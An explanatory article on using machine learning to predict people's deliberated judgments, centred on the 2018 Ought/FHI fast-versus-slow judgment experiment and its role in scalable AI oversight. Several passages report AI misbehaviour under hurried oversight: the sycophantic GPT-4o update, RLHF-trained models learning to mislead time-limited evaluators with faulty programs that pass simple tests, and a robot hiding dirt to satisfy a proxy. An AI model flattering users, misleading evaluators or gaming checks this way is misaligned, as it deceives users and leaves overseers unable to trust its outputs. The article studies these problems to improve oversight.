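# Predicting the outcomes of human deliberation with machine learning, and its use in overseeing AI

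## Deliberated judgments and the cost of oversight

Predicting human deliberation means training a machine learning model to forecast the answer a person or group would give after extended thought, research or discussion, without the deliberation taking place. Researchers began working on this because people need a long time to answer some questions well, and paying them to spend that time on every question would be too expensive. Proposed uses include recommending lectures, screening news stories and supervising AI systems, which produce far more output than people can check carefully.

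A claim by Mitt Romney illustrates the kind of question involved. In a television interview in May 2012, Romney, then running for US president, said that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of government but "actually cut it". A listener with half a minute to decide might well believe him. Jacobson (2012), in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, checked the claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He obtained the state's spending figures, worked out which budgets Romney could have influenced, and consulted six outside people. Spending had risen from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002 to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007, about 24%, and he rated the claim False. After adjusting for inflation, however, spending had fallen by about 0.3% over that period. Jacobson made a reasonable judgment call in using unadjusted dollars, since Romney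 had not qualified his claim.

The listener's guess is a *fast judgment*, an answer that a person gives within seconds or a few minutes, without extended research or discussion. Jacobson's verdict is a *slow judgment*, or deliberated judgment, which a person or group gives after deliberation. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) introduced these terms and set the limit for a fast judgment at roughly 30 seconds. The paper compares the two to System 1 (quick and intuitive) and System 2 (slow and analytical) thinking in psychology, but it distinguishes them by time spent and outside information used rather than by mental process, so a fast judgment can still involve some analysis.

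Deliberation covers at least three activities. One person may think alone, as in a Fermi problem, where the task is to estimate a quantity such as the weight of a blue whale from general knowledge and arithmetic, without looking anything up. One person may do research, as Jacobson did, and bring in facts they did not know at the start. Or several people may discuss the question and hear each other's arguments and objections. To forecast the result, a model must estimate what the person can work out in the first case, what the sources contain in the second, and who will persuade whom in the third.

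The best-documented form of group deliberation is the *deliberative poll*, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised in 1988. Fishkin and Luskin describe it as surveying a random sample of people before and after they deliberate. Between the surveys, participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have held more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. At one in South Korea in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, and support for South Korea having its own nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Stanford University takes such changes to represent what the whole public would conclude if it had the chance to become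 informed. This is the organisers' own interpretation, and it assumes that different briefing materials or another weekend's conversations would have produced similar changes.

### How ratings train an AI system

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on human judgments, most of them made quickly. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's outputs. Developers use these judgments, called *labels*, to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score outputs as those people would. They then train the original system to produce outputs that score higher. This last stage requires far more ratings than people can give, so the reward model scores the outputs instead.

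*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) sets out the mechanics for video games. An annotator watches two clips of play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward model assigns a score r to each clip, and the scores imply a probability that the annotator prefers clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. A reward model therefore already predicts human judgment, of whatever kind the labels recorded.

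Judging quickly loses little in an Atari game, where good play is mostly visible on the screen, but it causes trouble when quality is hard to see. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, so the clicks may not be the only cause. Before the release, some of the expert testers, who spend far longer with each model than ordinary users giving quick feedback, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because tests on a small number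 of users, measured partly by the same sort of quick feedback, looked good.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on how RLHF affects the judgments of evaluators with limited time. They distinguish what developers want (such as correct answers, which may take several untimed experts to establish) from the ratings that individuals give under time limits, and both of these from the training reward, which imitates the ratings. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Recruited evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more correct. The rate at which they approved incorrect output rose by 18.3 percentage points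 for programs, and from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the question-answering set-ups.

Haste is only part of the explanation. It cannot explain the question-answering result, because that reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit. It fits the programming result better. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model produced faulty programs that still passed the tests its evaluators wrote. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the general problem: a reward model learns what people approve of, and a system in training can exploit any gap between that and what is good.

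### Scalable oversight and its price

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems where reliable human evaluation is scarce, expensive or beyond unaided people. The definition combines two problems that entered the literature separately: evaluation can be too expensive to do often, or too difficult for people to do without help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the first with the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its developers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result in detail. That would take too long for every training example, so they rely on signals such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by sweeping the mess under the rug. Oversight in this sense means making good use of a limited evaluation budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*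 (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) keeps this original meaning and treats the task as reducing the cost of high-quality supervision.

Later authors mostly mean a harder problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Iterated amplification and debate, which give the human judge help from AI systems, are meant for that version. Predicting slow judgments belongs with the original problem, because it can reduce the human time needed to obtain a judgment but cannot by itself supply one that people would fail to reach however long they took.

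In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought, a research organisation that worked on machine learning for deliberation, supposes that a single slow judgment about a version of the Romney claim could take five hours. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The same number of 30-second judgments would take about 83 hours. If three people deliberated separately on each case, to see whether they agree, the slow judgments would take 150,000 hours.

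The five-hour figure is an illustration. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports measured times from an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals judge work from their own occupations, such as legal documents and slide decks. A first review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues think are too low for experts with that much experience. Ten thousand such reviews would take about 18,000 hours and cost $860,000. At five hours each, they would take 50,000 hours and cost about $2.4 million at the same hourly rate.

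A large AI company can afford that for a single dataset, if it is willing to pay. But training changes the system being supervised, and with it the outputs that need judging. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), reward models trained on a fixed set of labels did poorly, and systems that maximised their scores sometimes behaved bizarrely. The remedy was to keep collecting judgments during training. Deployment then adds more decisions to judge. In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects that careful oversight of every action will remain too expensive in both phases. Group deliberation takes even more of people's time. If 200 people each give a dozen hours to a deliberative poll, they spend 2,400 hours on one topic.

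The natural response is to have people deliberate on a few cases and to predict the outcome for the rest. A *predictor* is a model that forecasts a slow judgment without anyone deliberating. It can learn from a few slow labels and many more fast ones, which are cheap and sometimes free, as when a website already records its users' clicks. Evans and colleagues built a dataset in 2018 to try this. The developers can also run an occasional *audit*, in which people do deliberate on a case, and use the result to check and retrain the predictor.

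Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that is close to a predictor of this kind. It predicts which of two work products an expert would prefer, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They offer it as a cheap but incomplete substitute for the experts. The result is encouraging for comparisons that take an hour or two, though the 71% figure also shows how much careful professionals disagree.

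### Four targets

That disagreement raises the question of what exactly a predictor should predict. Four answers are easy to confuse, partly because they often coincide.

| Target | How to find it out | The Romney claim |
|---|---|---|
| What a person says now | Ask for an answer within seconds or minutes | A first guess, perhaps "true" |
| What the person would say after deliberating | Give the same person time and sources, then ask | Probably "false", unless the person adjusts for inflation |
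| What a group would conclude | Let several people discuss, then take a verdict or a vote | Agreement on a yardstick, or a split |
| What is true | Consult evidence that does not depend on opinion | Spending in plain dollars rose by about 24% |

Most feedback training aims at the first row. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticize it for fitting an AI system to the supervisor's "immediate, superficial" wishes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes a very demanding version of the second row: the answer people would give if they had all relevant knowledge, unlimited time and a warning about their own biases. Philosophers call this end point *reflective equilibrium*. Researchers can't collect labels for it, but they can collect the answers people give after an hour or a weekend. A predictor trained on those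 answers inherits whatever mistakes people still make at that point.

The second and fourth targets differ for that reason, and they can be hard to distinguish even on factual questions. Evans and colleagues treat PolitiFact's verdicts as the truth about political statements, but note in a footnote that such a verdict is itself only an expert's especially slow judgment. Other questions have no factual answer, so the only thing to predict is a person's considered opinion, such as a researcher's view of how useful a new paper will be for her own work.

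A group's conclusion also differs from a collection of individual ones. A jury must agree on a verdict, whereas a deliberative poll ends by surveying the participants again, so its result is a set of percentages. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects some disagreement about right and wrong to remain even at reflective equilibrium. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects the same for technical questions that matter for AI safety, such as how strongly an experiment indicates whether an AI system is scheming against its developers. It objects that current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each such question. When experts disagree, "the deliberated answer" means little until someone specifies whose deliberation counts.

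### Squared error and calibration

Many of these forecasts are probabilities, and two measures of their quality recur in the literature. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower squared error is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 90% chance of being true. The error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, so confident mistakes add a large error. Someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25 on yes-or-no questions, which is a convenient baseline for a competent forecaster to beat. The baseline changes when the target is a person's slow judgment, because that judgment may itself be a probability. If Alice would settle on 80% after an hour's research and the model forecasts 60%, the error is 0.04 whether or not the claim is true. When people's judgments rarely stray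 far from 50%, always forecasting 50% gives a low error that overstates the forecaster's skill.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% should turn out to be true. A calibrated model can still be of little use. If 40% of a politician's statements are false, a model that gives every statement a 40% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the false statements from the true ones. Calibration becomes valuable when a model also separates easy cases from hard ones, because its developers can then accept the confident forecasts and reserve real deliberation for the doubtful ones. Ought also wants predictors to stay calibrated on cases unlike any in their training data, so that they can detect unfamiliar cases and refer them to a human.

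## The 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones

Evans and colleagues had to collect their own data, because no existing dataset paired a person's fast judgment with the same person's slow one. Researchers have large collections of slow judgments, such as film reviews, referees' scores for academic papers and court verdicts. But a referee does not record what she thought after 30 seconds, or whether she then spent ten minutes on the paper or two hours. A model trained only on referees' scores cannot learn when a first impression predicts a considered opinion.

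The team came from Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at the University of Oxford. The team eventually decided that its dataset was unlikely to be good for testing predictors, and its reasons are much of what makes the project valuable.

### Two tasks and a web app

In the first task, Fermi Comparisons, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. For example, they judged whether the population of Moscow times the smaller angle, in degrees, between the hands of a clock at 1:45 is less than 15 million. The hands are 142.5 degrees apart, so the claim is true only if Moscow has fewer than about 105,000 inhabitants. Someone who works out the angle can be nearly certain of the answer, while someone with 15 seconds may have to guess. People weren't allowed to look anything up, since a search would have made the task trivial.

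In Politifact Truth Judgments, people judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, such as Rob Portman's claim that "Since the stimulus package was passed, Ohio has lost over 100,000 more jobs." In this task they could use a search engine, and PolitiFact's verdict counted as the right answer. In both tasks, people answered with a probability and aimed to minimize its squared error against the truth.

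Each person answered the same question three times, with more time at each stage.

| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Further time for the medium judgment | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Further time for the slow judgment | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

People had at most 4 minutes 15 seconds to make a slow judgment in Fermi and 8 minutes in Politifact. They could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less.

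The team had first run a pilot with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It struggled to set rewards that would stop workers from entering 50% every time without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers. For the main experiment, it used social media to recruit volunteers who wanted to improve their probabilistic judgment. They used a now-discontinued web app called ThinkAgain, where Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy and calibration.

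ThinkAgain also had a third game, for machine learning researchers. They judged how useful a paper was for their own research, and in return Ought promised to recommend papers they might like. This was the only one of the three tasks that depended on personal preference. Too few researchers contributed, so the team abandoned the game.

### The prediction problem

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, gives an invented example of how a judgment develops. Alice considers Romney's claim that he cut the government of Massachusetts. After 20 seconds she gives it a 50% chance of being true, after a minute 40%, after about five minutes 20% and after nine minutes 25%. After days of research she settles on 0%. The aim is to predict her final answer from quick ones, both hers and other people's.

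The 2018 experiment defined the target more narrowly. It wrote h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gives to question q at stage t, where t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. A model produces a forecast ĥ(q, u, 2) of the slow judgment. Its loss is the mean squared error over T, the set of question-user pairs held back for testing:

loss = (1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

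The experiment stopped after a few minutes, so its "slow" judgment corresponds to Alice's 25% rather than her final 0%, and a perfect model would predict 25%. In the pilot, the models instead had to predict the right answer.

Every user who gave a fast judgment on a question also gave a slow one, but a developer with a limited budget would not have that many slow judgments. The team simulated this scarcity by *masking*, or hiding, most of the slow judgments from the models during training. Light masking kept the slow judgment for 10% of question-user pairs. Heavy masking kept it for 3%, which is fewer than 190 slow judgments in the Fermi data and fewer than 80 in the Politifact data.

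For each test case, the team removed the user's medium judgment on that question from the training data, and removed the fast one with 80% probability. Most slow judgments therefore had to be predicted without the user's own first impression, so the experiment mainly tested whether other people's answers, and the user's answers to other questions, were informative. The team also drew the test cases at random from the whole dataset, so the same users and questions could appear in both training and testing. A model could do fairly well by using other people's answers to the same question, which are not available when the question is new.

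### How the models made their forecasts

Most of the models used *collaborative filtering*, a technique that predicts someone's rating of a film or song from the ratings of similar people. In this study, people rated questions with probabilities instead of films with stars. Film ratings have no equivalent of the three stages, so for the two standard algorithms the team treated each person as three separate users, one for each stage (fast, medium and slow).

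*K-nearest neighbours* finds the users whose answers to other questions most resemble Alice's and averages their answers to the question being predicted. This works only if users have answered some of the same questions. Half of the Fermi users answered five questions or fewer. If the app had drawn questions at random, only about one in a hundred pairs of users with five answers each would have had a question in common.

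*Singular value decomposition* (SVD), in the form that recommender systems commonly use, describes every question and every user by a short list of numbers and fits these numbers to the known answers. The forecast is a sum:

ĥ = μ + b_q + b_u + v_q · w_u

Here μ is the average of all judgments, b_q measures how far answers to this question tend to lie above or below that average, and b_u does the same for the user's answers. The last term multiplies the question's list by the user's list, so in principle the model can represent someone who is confident about sport and hesitant about science. But five answers from a typical person are very little data for learning such a pattern, so the forecast must depend mostly on the averages.

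*Neural collaborative filtering* also learns a list of numbers for each question and each user, but it feeds them into a neural network that outputs a sequence of judgments, one for each stage. This preserves the order of the stages, which nearest neighbours and SVD discard. A linear variant forces the judgment to change by equal steps from one stage to the next.

*Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression* ignores who gave which answer. For each question, it fits a straight line through everyone's judgments over time. If the fast judgments average 60% and the medium ones 70%, the line predicts 80% for the slow ones. The model is hierarchical because it estimates the lines for all questions together, so when a question has only two or three answers, its line stays close to the typical one.

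### What the errors show

The scores below are mean squared errors.

| Model | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, heavy masking | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural, linear | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Neural | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
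| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

On Fermi, the best model's error was 29% lower than that of a constant guess of 50%. On Politifact it was 10% lower. With heavy masking, the best reductions fell to 19% on Fermi and 7% on Politifact. The team had expected the neural models to do well, but on Fermi they barely differed from the constant guess. Hierarchical regression did best on the unmasked data although it ignores who the user is and what the question says, which suggests that the other models gained little from trying to tell users apart. The table gives no margins of error, so the gap of 0.001 between regression and SVD on Politifact is not evidence that regression is better.

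On Politifact, hiding 97% of the slow judgments raised the best error only from 0.123 to 0.127. Fast judgments may be able to largely replace slow ones, but it is at least as likely that the slow judgments gave the models little to learn from in the first place, since the dataset has only about 1.5 of them per statement (and about 2.6 per Fermi question).

The two "Clairvoyant" models were given the right answers, which no real predictor would have. The plain version forecasts that everyone will end up certain of the truth, and did far worse than a constant forecast of 50%. To see why, suppose five people deliberate about a true statement and finish at 5%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The table gives the squared error of three possible forecasts for each person.

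| Slow judgment | Forecast 100% | Forecast 50% | Forecast 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.203 | 0.348 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.130 |
| Average | 0.245 | 0.135 | 0.115 |

A forecast of 100% correctly treats the statement as true but predicts people's judgments poorly. Nearly three quarters of its error comes from the one person who was confidently mistaken. The 64% in the last column is the average of the five judgments. Clairvoyant Mean does roughly the same thing, forecasting the probability that people typically give when a statement is true, or when it is false. The scores in this invented example are close to the real Politifact scores of 0.242, 0.137 and 0.112.

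The Clairvoyant score also reveals how well the users themselves did. The squared distance between a judgment and the truth is the same whichever of the two counts as the forecast, so 0.242 is the users' own error on the political statements. After as much as eight minutes with a search engine, the volunteers' probabilities were hardly better than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25 against the truth. Some algebra also gives the average probability that they placed on the right answer:

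average = 0.75 + (error of always 50%) − (Clairvoyant error)

This comes to about 65% for Politifact and 67% for Fermi. A predictor trained on these judgments would learn to forecast the answers of people who were still quite unsure or mistaken when their time ended.

On Politifact, Clairvoyant Mean beat all the real models. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that a language model that could predict the truth would improve the forecasts. On Fermi, hierarchical regression beat Clairvoyant Mean without access to the answers, scoring 0.098 against 0.111 (lower is better). Other people's judgments probably helped there because they show how hard a question is as well as which answer is more likely.

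### Why the models learned so little

Evans and colleagues put much of the blame on their data, in which the fast and slow judgments were too similar. Users often started at 50% and grew more confident in one direction, but those who were confident at the start seldom changed their answer. Accuracy also improved less than the team had hoped.

The pilot had four stages and 500 questions per task. Evans reports that accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi, and from 56% to 65% on Politifact. From one stage to the next, people moved their answers across 50% at most 13% of the time. When FHI announced the project, it stated that people give better answers on both tasks when they have more time. This is true of the share of correct answers, but the pilot participants' squared error on Politifact tended to rise with time, because their accuracy didn't improve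 enough to justify their added confidence. Even the most accurate fifth of them stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

The gap between fast and slow judgments can be wider on harder tasks. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) asked ten students to estimate quantities they could not find directly online, such as the number of smartphone users in Dhaka. The students gave a gut estimate within 30 seconds, then had eight minutes with Google, a calculator and a notepad. Their gut estimates were typically too low by a factor of about six, while their deliberated answers were, on average, only slightly too low. Deliberation brought the answer closer to the truth in 62.9% of 54 trials. The sample is small, and the reduction in error became statistically significant only after the researchers corrected for misread questions and calculator mistakes.

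In the same experiment, the size of a student's first error did little to predict the size of the second (the correlation was 0.26 and not statistically significant). This suggests a difficulty in designing a better dataset. Predicting the result of deliberation is more useful when deliberation changes people's answers a lot, but the fast judgment may then be a poor predictor. Longer time limits also don't guarantee deeper thought. In a second experiment with 48 students, Salikutluk and Jäkel again allowed eight minutes, and the students used 4 minutes 39 seconds on average. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks in which a little more work makes the answer a little better, so that people have a reason to continue.

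Differences between users were hard to distinguish from noise. The team ranked users by their accuracy on a random half of the data, compared them on the other half, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. This is unsurprising, because half the users answered five questions or fewer, and one lucky guess in five raises a person's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Collaborative filtering works for films because people's tastes differ and stay fairly stable. On a factual question, everyone is trying to reach the same answer, so a model can use only differences in knowledge or confidence, and detecting those takes many answers per person. The team suggests collecting more judgments from each user, giving users practice questions, and choosing tasks where people have reason to disagree, like the abandoned one on machine learning papers.

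The answers also carried little information, because each was one of 20 possible probabilities about a yes-or-no question. Evans and colleagues add that slow judgments on true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the Clairvoyant error in their table, which could not have been much above 0.16 if nearly all judgments had been that close to the truth. Many users must therefore have finished near 50% or on the wrong side of it.

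One remedy is to collect richer answers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) uses them for a related problem. It combines crowd workers' ratings of a statement on several dimensions with records of the workers' behavior to predict the verdicts of two professional fact-checkers, PolitiFact and Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check. It does not predict the slow judgments of the workers who gave the ratings.

Finally, there were too few questions. A model that could tell from the wording which questions were easy and which were misleading would have had a considerable advantage. But each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the team tried overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples instead of patterns that hold for new ones. Evans and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, because a model that relies on other people's answers is no use for a question that nobody has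 answered yet. They suggest collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments to keep the cost down, or choosing a subject on which language models already do well.

Better algorithms might have found patterns in the data that these ones missed. To test this, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, two members of the team, predicted users' slow judgments by hand from the judgments in the training set. According to Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), they found the task very challenging and did about as well as a simple model. Their result is some evidence that the algorithms had not overlooked obvious patterns, though only two people tried the task.

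Stuhlmüller alone had spent about 400 hours on the project, and Ought considered the scientific gain small for that much labour. It still thought the problem was important, but it paused further work until it could use data from Factored Cognition, its project on answering difficult questions by dividing them into small pieces for different people. It worried that lessons from Fermi estimates and political statements might not apply to the setting it cared about.

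### What stronger language models would change

The shortage of questions matters much less today. A current language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it does not need millions of examples to recognise that the Moscow question becomes easy once someone works out the angle. It can also do the arithmetic, so on Fermi it could come close to having the information the Clairvoyant models had.

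Political statements are less straightforward. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested how well models of various sizes, some with reasoning and web search, could predict PolitiFact's verdicts. The models still needed selected background material to be reliable. Models have improved since then, but even a good score on the 2018 statements would be hard to interpret, because PolitiFact publishes its verdicts and a model may have seen them in training or find them in a search.

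Knowing the answer would also solve only part of the problem. A model that assigns full confidence to the truth would match the Clairvoyant model, which had an error of 0.242 on Politifact. To do well, a model must estimate how far an ordinary volunteer will get in eight minutes, which means recognising the statements that mislead people and the searches that turn up nothing useful. Language models may be able to do this, since they were trained on a lot of writing by people who were mistaken, but the 2018 results provide no evidence either way.

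Other obstacles lie in the judgments themselves and would remain with any model. No model can learn much about a person from five answers, or work out what someone who stopped after two minutes would have concluded after an afternoon's research. The data also cannot show how much of the remaining error is unavoidable, because measuring this would require asking the same people to deliberate on the same question again.

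Ought has made the dataset and code public, along with a script that generates new Fermi questions. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published rerun with a current language model. A rerun would be inexpensive, and it would be most informative if it kept entire questions out of the training data, so that the model had to work from the wording alone. The generated questions could be used to check whether a model can solve them, but they come without human judgments, so testing forecasts of deliberation on them would require recruiting people again.

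## Training on many quick labels and few deliberated ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many fast judgments that are often wrong, a few slow ones that are mostly right, or a mixture. The 2018 masking experiment is a poor guide to how many slow judgments a developer needs, because its fast and slow judgments were so similar.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off on yes-or-no questions adapted from standard language tests, such as whether a proposed answer to a question about a short story is correct. They priced a correct label at an imaginary $1 and an unreliable, or *weak*, label at 10 cents. They then *fine-tuned* a language model, Llama-3 8B, by training it further on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy they reached within each budget, averaged over three tests on which guessing would score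 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Roughly what the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 1,200 weak, 135 correct |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,100 correct |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. On a small budget, up to about $64, many weak labels work best, because a few dozen correct labels are too few to teach the model the task, while several hundred weak ones at least improve it. On a large budget, correct labels work best, because the developer can afford enough of them to complete the training without weak ones. On budgets in between, a mixture works best, because once the model has learned most of what weak labels can teach, it improves more if the next dollar is spent on correct ones.

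The shares in the table are shares of labels, not of spending. At $257, nine labels in ten are weak, but the correct ones account for about half of the spending. At $1,025, the weak labels account for about 4% of it. The accuracies have margins of 1 to 3 points, so the exact mixtures are uncertain. A dollar here means the price of one correct label. If each correct label were a five-hour expert judgment at the wages in GDPval, the "$257" budget would come to about $60,000.

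The price of weak labels matters mostly on small budgets. When Mallen and Belrose cut the price from 10 cents to 1 cent per label, the accuracy of one variant of their method rose from 59% to 69% on a $17 budget but did not change on budgets of $257 or more. At 50 cents, weak labels were hardly worth buying. On a $1,025 budget, every fine-tuned variant did best with correct labels only. Hurried judgments are closer to the 1-cent case, so a developer can afford many of them, but beyond some point more will not help.

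More capable models strengthen the case for fewer, better labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 256 correct examples brought out most of the knowledge in the larger Llama-3 70B, but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose think that such training mostly draws out knowledge already in the model, which they call *elicitation*. It is less clear that a model already contains the knowledge needed to predict how a citizens' panel will change its mind after a weekend of discussion. If it has to learn this from the labels, it may need far more of them.

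When a model does have to learn from the labels, the benefit of adding more can shrink quickly. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) reports that an image classifier trained on 703 labels was 61.2% accurate, while one trained on 14,049, about twenty times as many, was 71.0% accurate. Developers of commercial-scale reward models have also come to favour careful labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Human effort went into only a couple of percent of the final training data, yet the developers credit it with most of the improvement. Slow judgments in the 2018 Politifact task could take longer than even the slowest of these comparisons.

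A more basic limitation of Mallen and Belrose's experiment is that the weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, rather than from hurried people. They had first trained this model on 8,000 correct answers. As of October 2026, no published repeat appears to have used people for both the quick and the deliberated labels. Whether the three regimes carry over to human labels depends on the kind of mistakes hurried people make.

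### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose that quick raters are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If five of them vote on each case, the majority is right whenever at least three are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five quick labels is about as accurate as one fairly good label. But if all the raters get the same quarter of the cases wrong, the majority is still right only 75% of the time, even with five hundred raters.

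Training a model has a similar effect to taking a vote. Random mistakes on similar cases tend to cancel, but the model learns a shared mistake as if it were a real pattern. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its theoretical framework, that a model trained on biased weak labels does not converge on the right answer, however many labels it receives.

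When quick raters all make the same mistake, only deliberated labels on the cases they misjudge can correct it, and how much these labels correct depends on whether the cases have something in common. For example, every quick rater might misjudge the same 2,500 of 10,000 political statements. If the developer pays for deliberation on 400 statements chosen at random, deliberation will overturn the quick label on about 100 of them. If most of these 100 quote an accurate figure without its context, a model can learn that quick ratings of such statements are often wrong, and may correct many of the other 2,400. The developer will have paid for 400 deliberations to correct only about 100 labels if the model can't recognise anything those statements have in common.

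Agreement between raters does not show whether they share an error. Let f be the right answer to a question, c an error that all raters share, and e₁ and e₂ the individual errors of two raters. Their answers are f + c + e₁ and f + c + e₂, which differ by e₁ − e₂ whatever the values of f and c. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out the consequences for a developer who must decide how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. It constructs two situations in which all the unlabelled data and all the supervisors' answers are identical, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. The developer therefore cannot find out which situation holds by collecting more unlabelled data or more answers from the supervisors.

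In Li and Cai's analysis, a modest number of correct labels can be enough, and the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complex the trained model is. Their proofs cover only linear learners, not ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, so the result supports collecting some deliberated labels but doesn't show how many to collect.

### Specialists who discuss their disagreements

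In one medical study, the deliberated labels came from discussion among experts. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to loss of sight, from photographs on a five-step scale. The signs are small and graders often disagree. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded each photograph separately and then discussed every one on which they differed until they reached a consensus, a process called *adjudication*.

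On the final test photographs, individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%, missing 25 of the 210 cases, 22 of which it had graded as no retinopathy. Discussion also changed the specialists' standard. They found that the official definitions left grey areas, agreed on finer definitions, and graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. A consensus label therefore depends partly on the particular discussion, and three other specialists might have defined some grades differently.

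If the three specialists had missed cases independently, a majority vote would have caught about 87%, close to the actual figure. This is only weak evidence for voting, because the study could hardly have revealed a mistake that all three shared. They discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so if all three overlooked the same damage, their error became the official answer.

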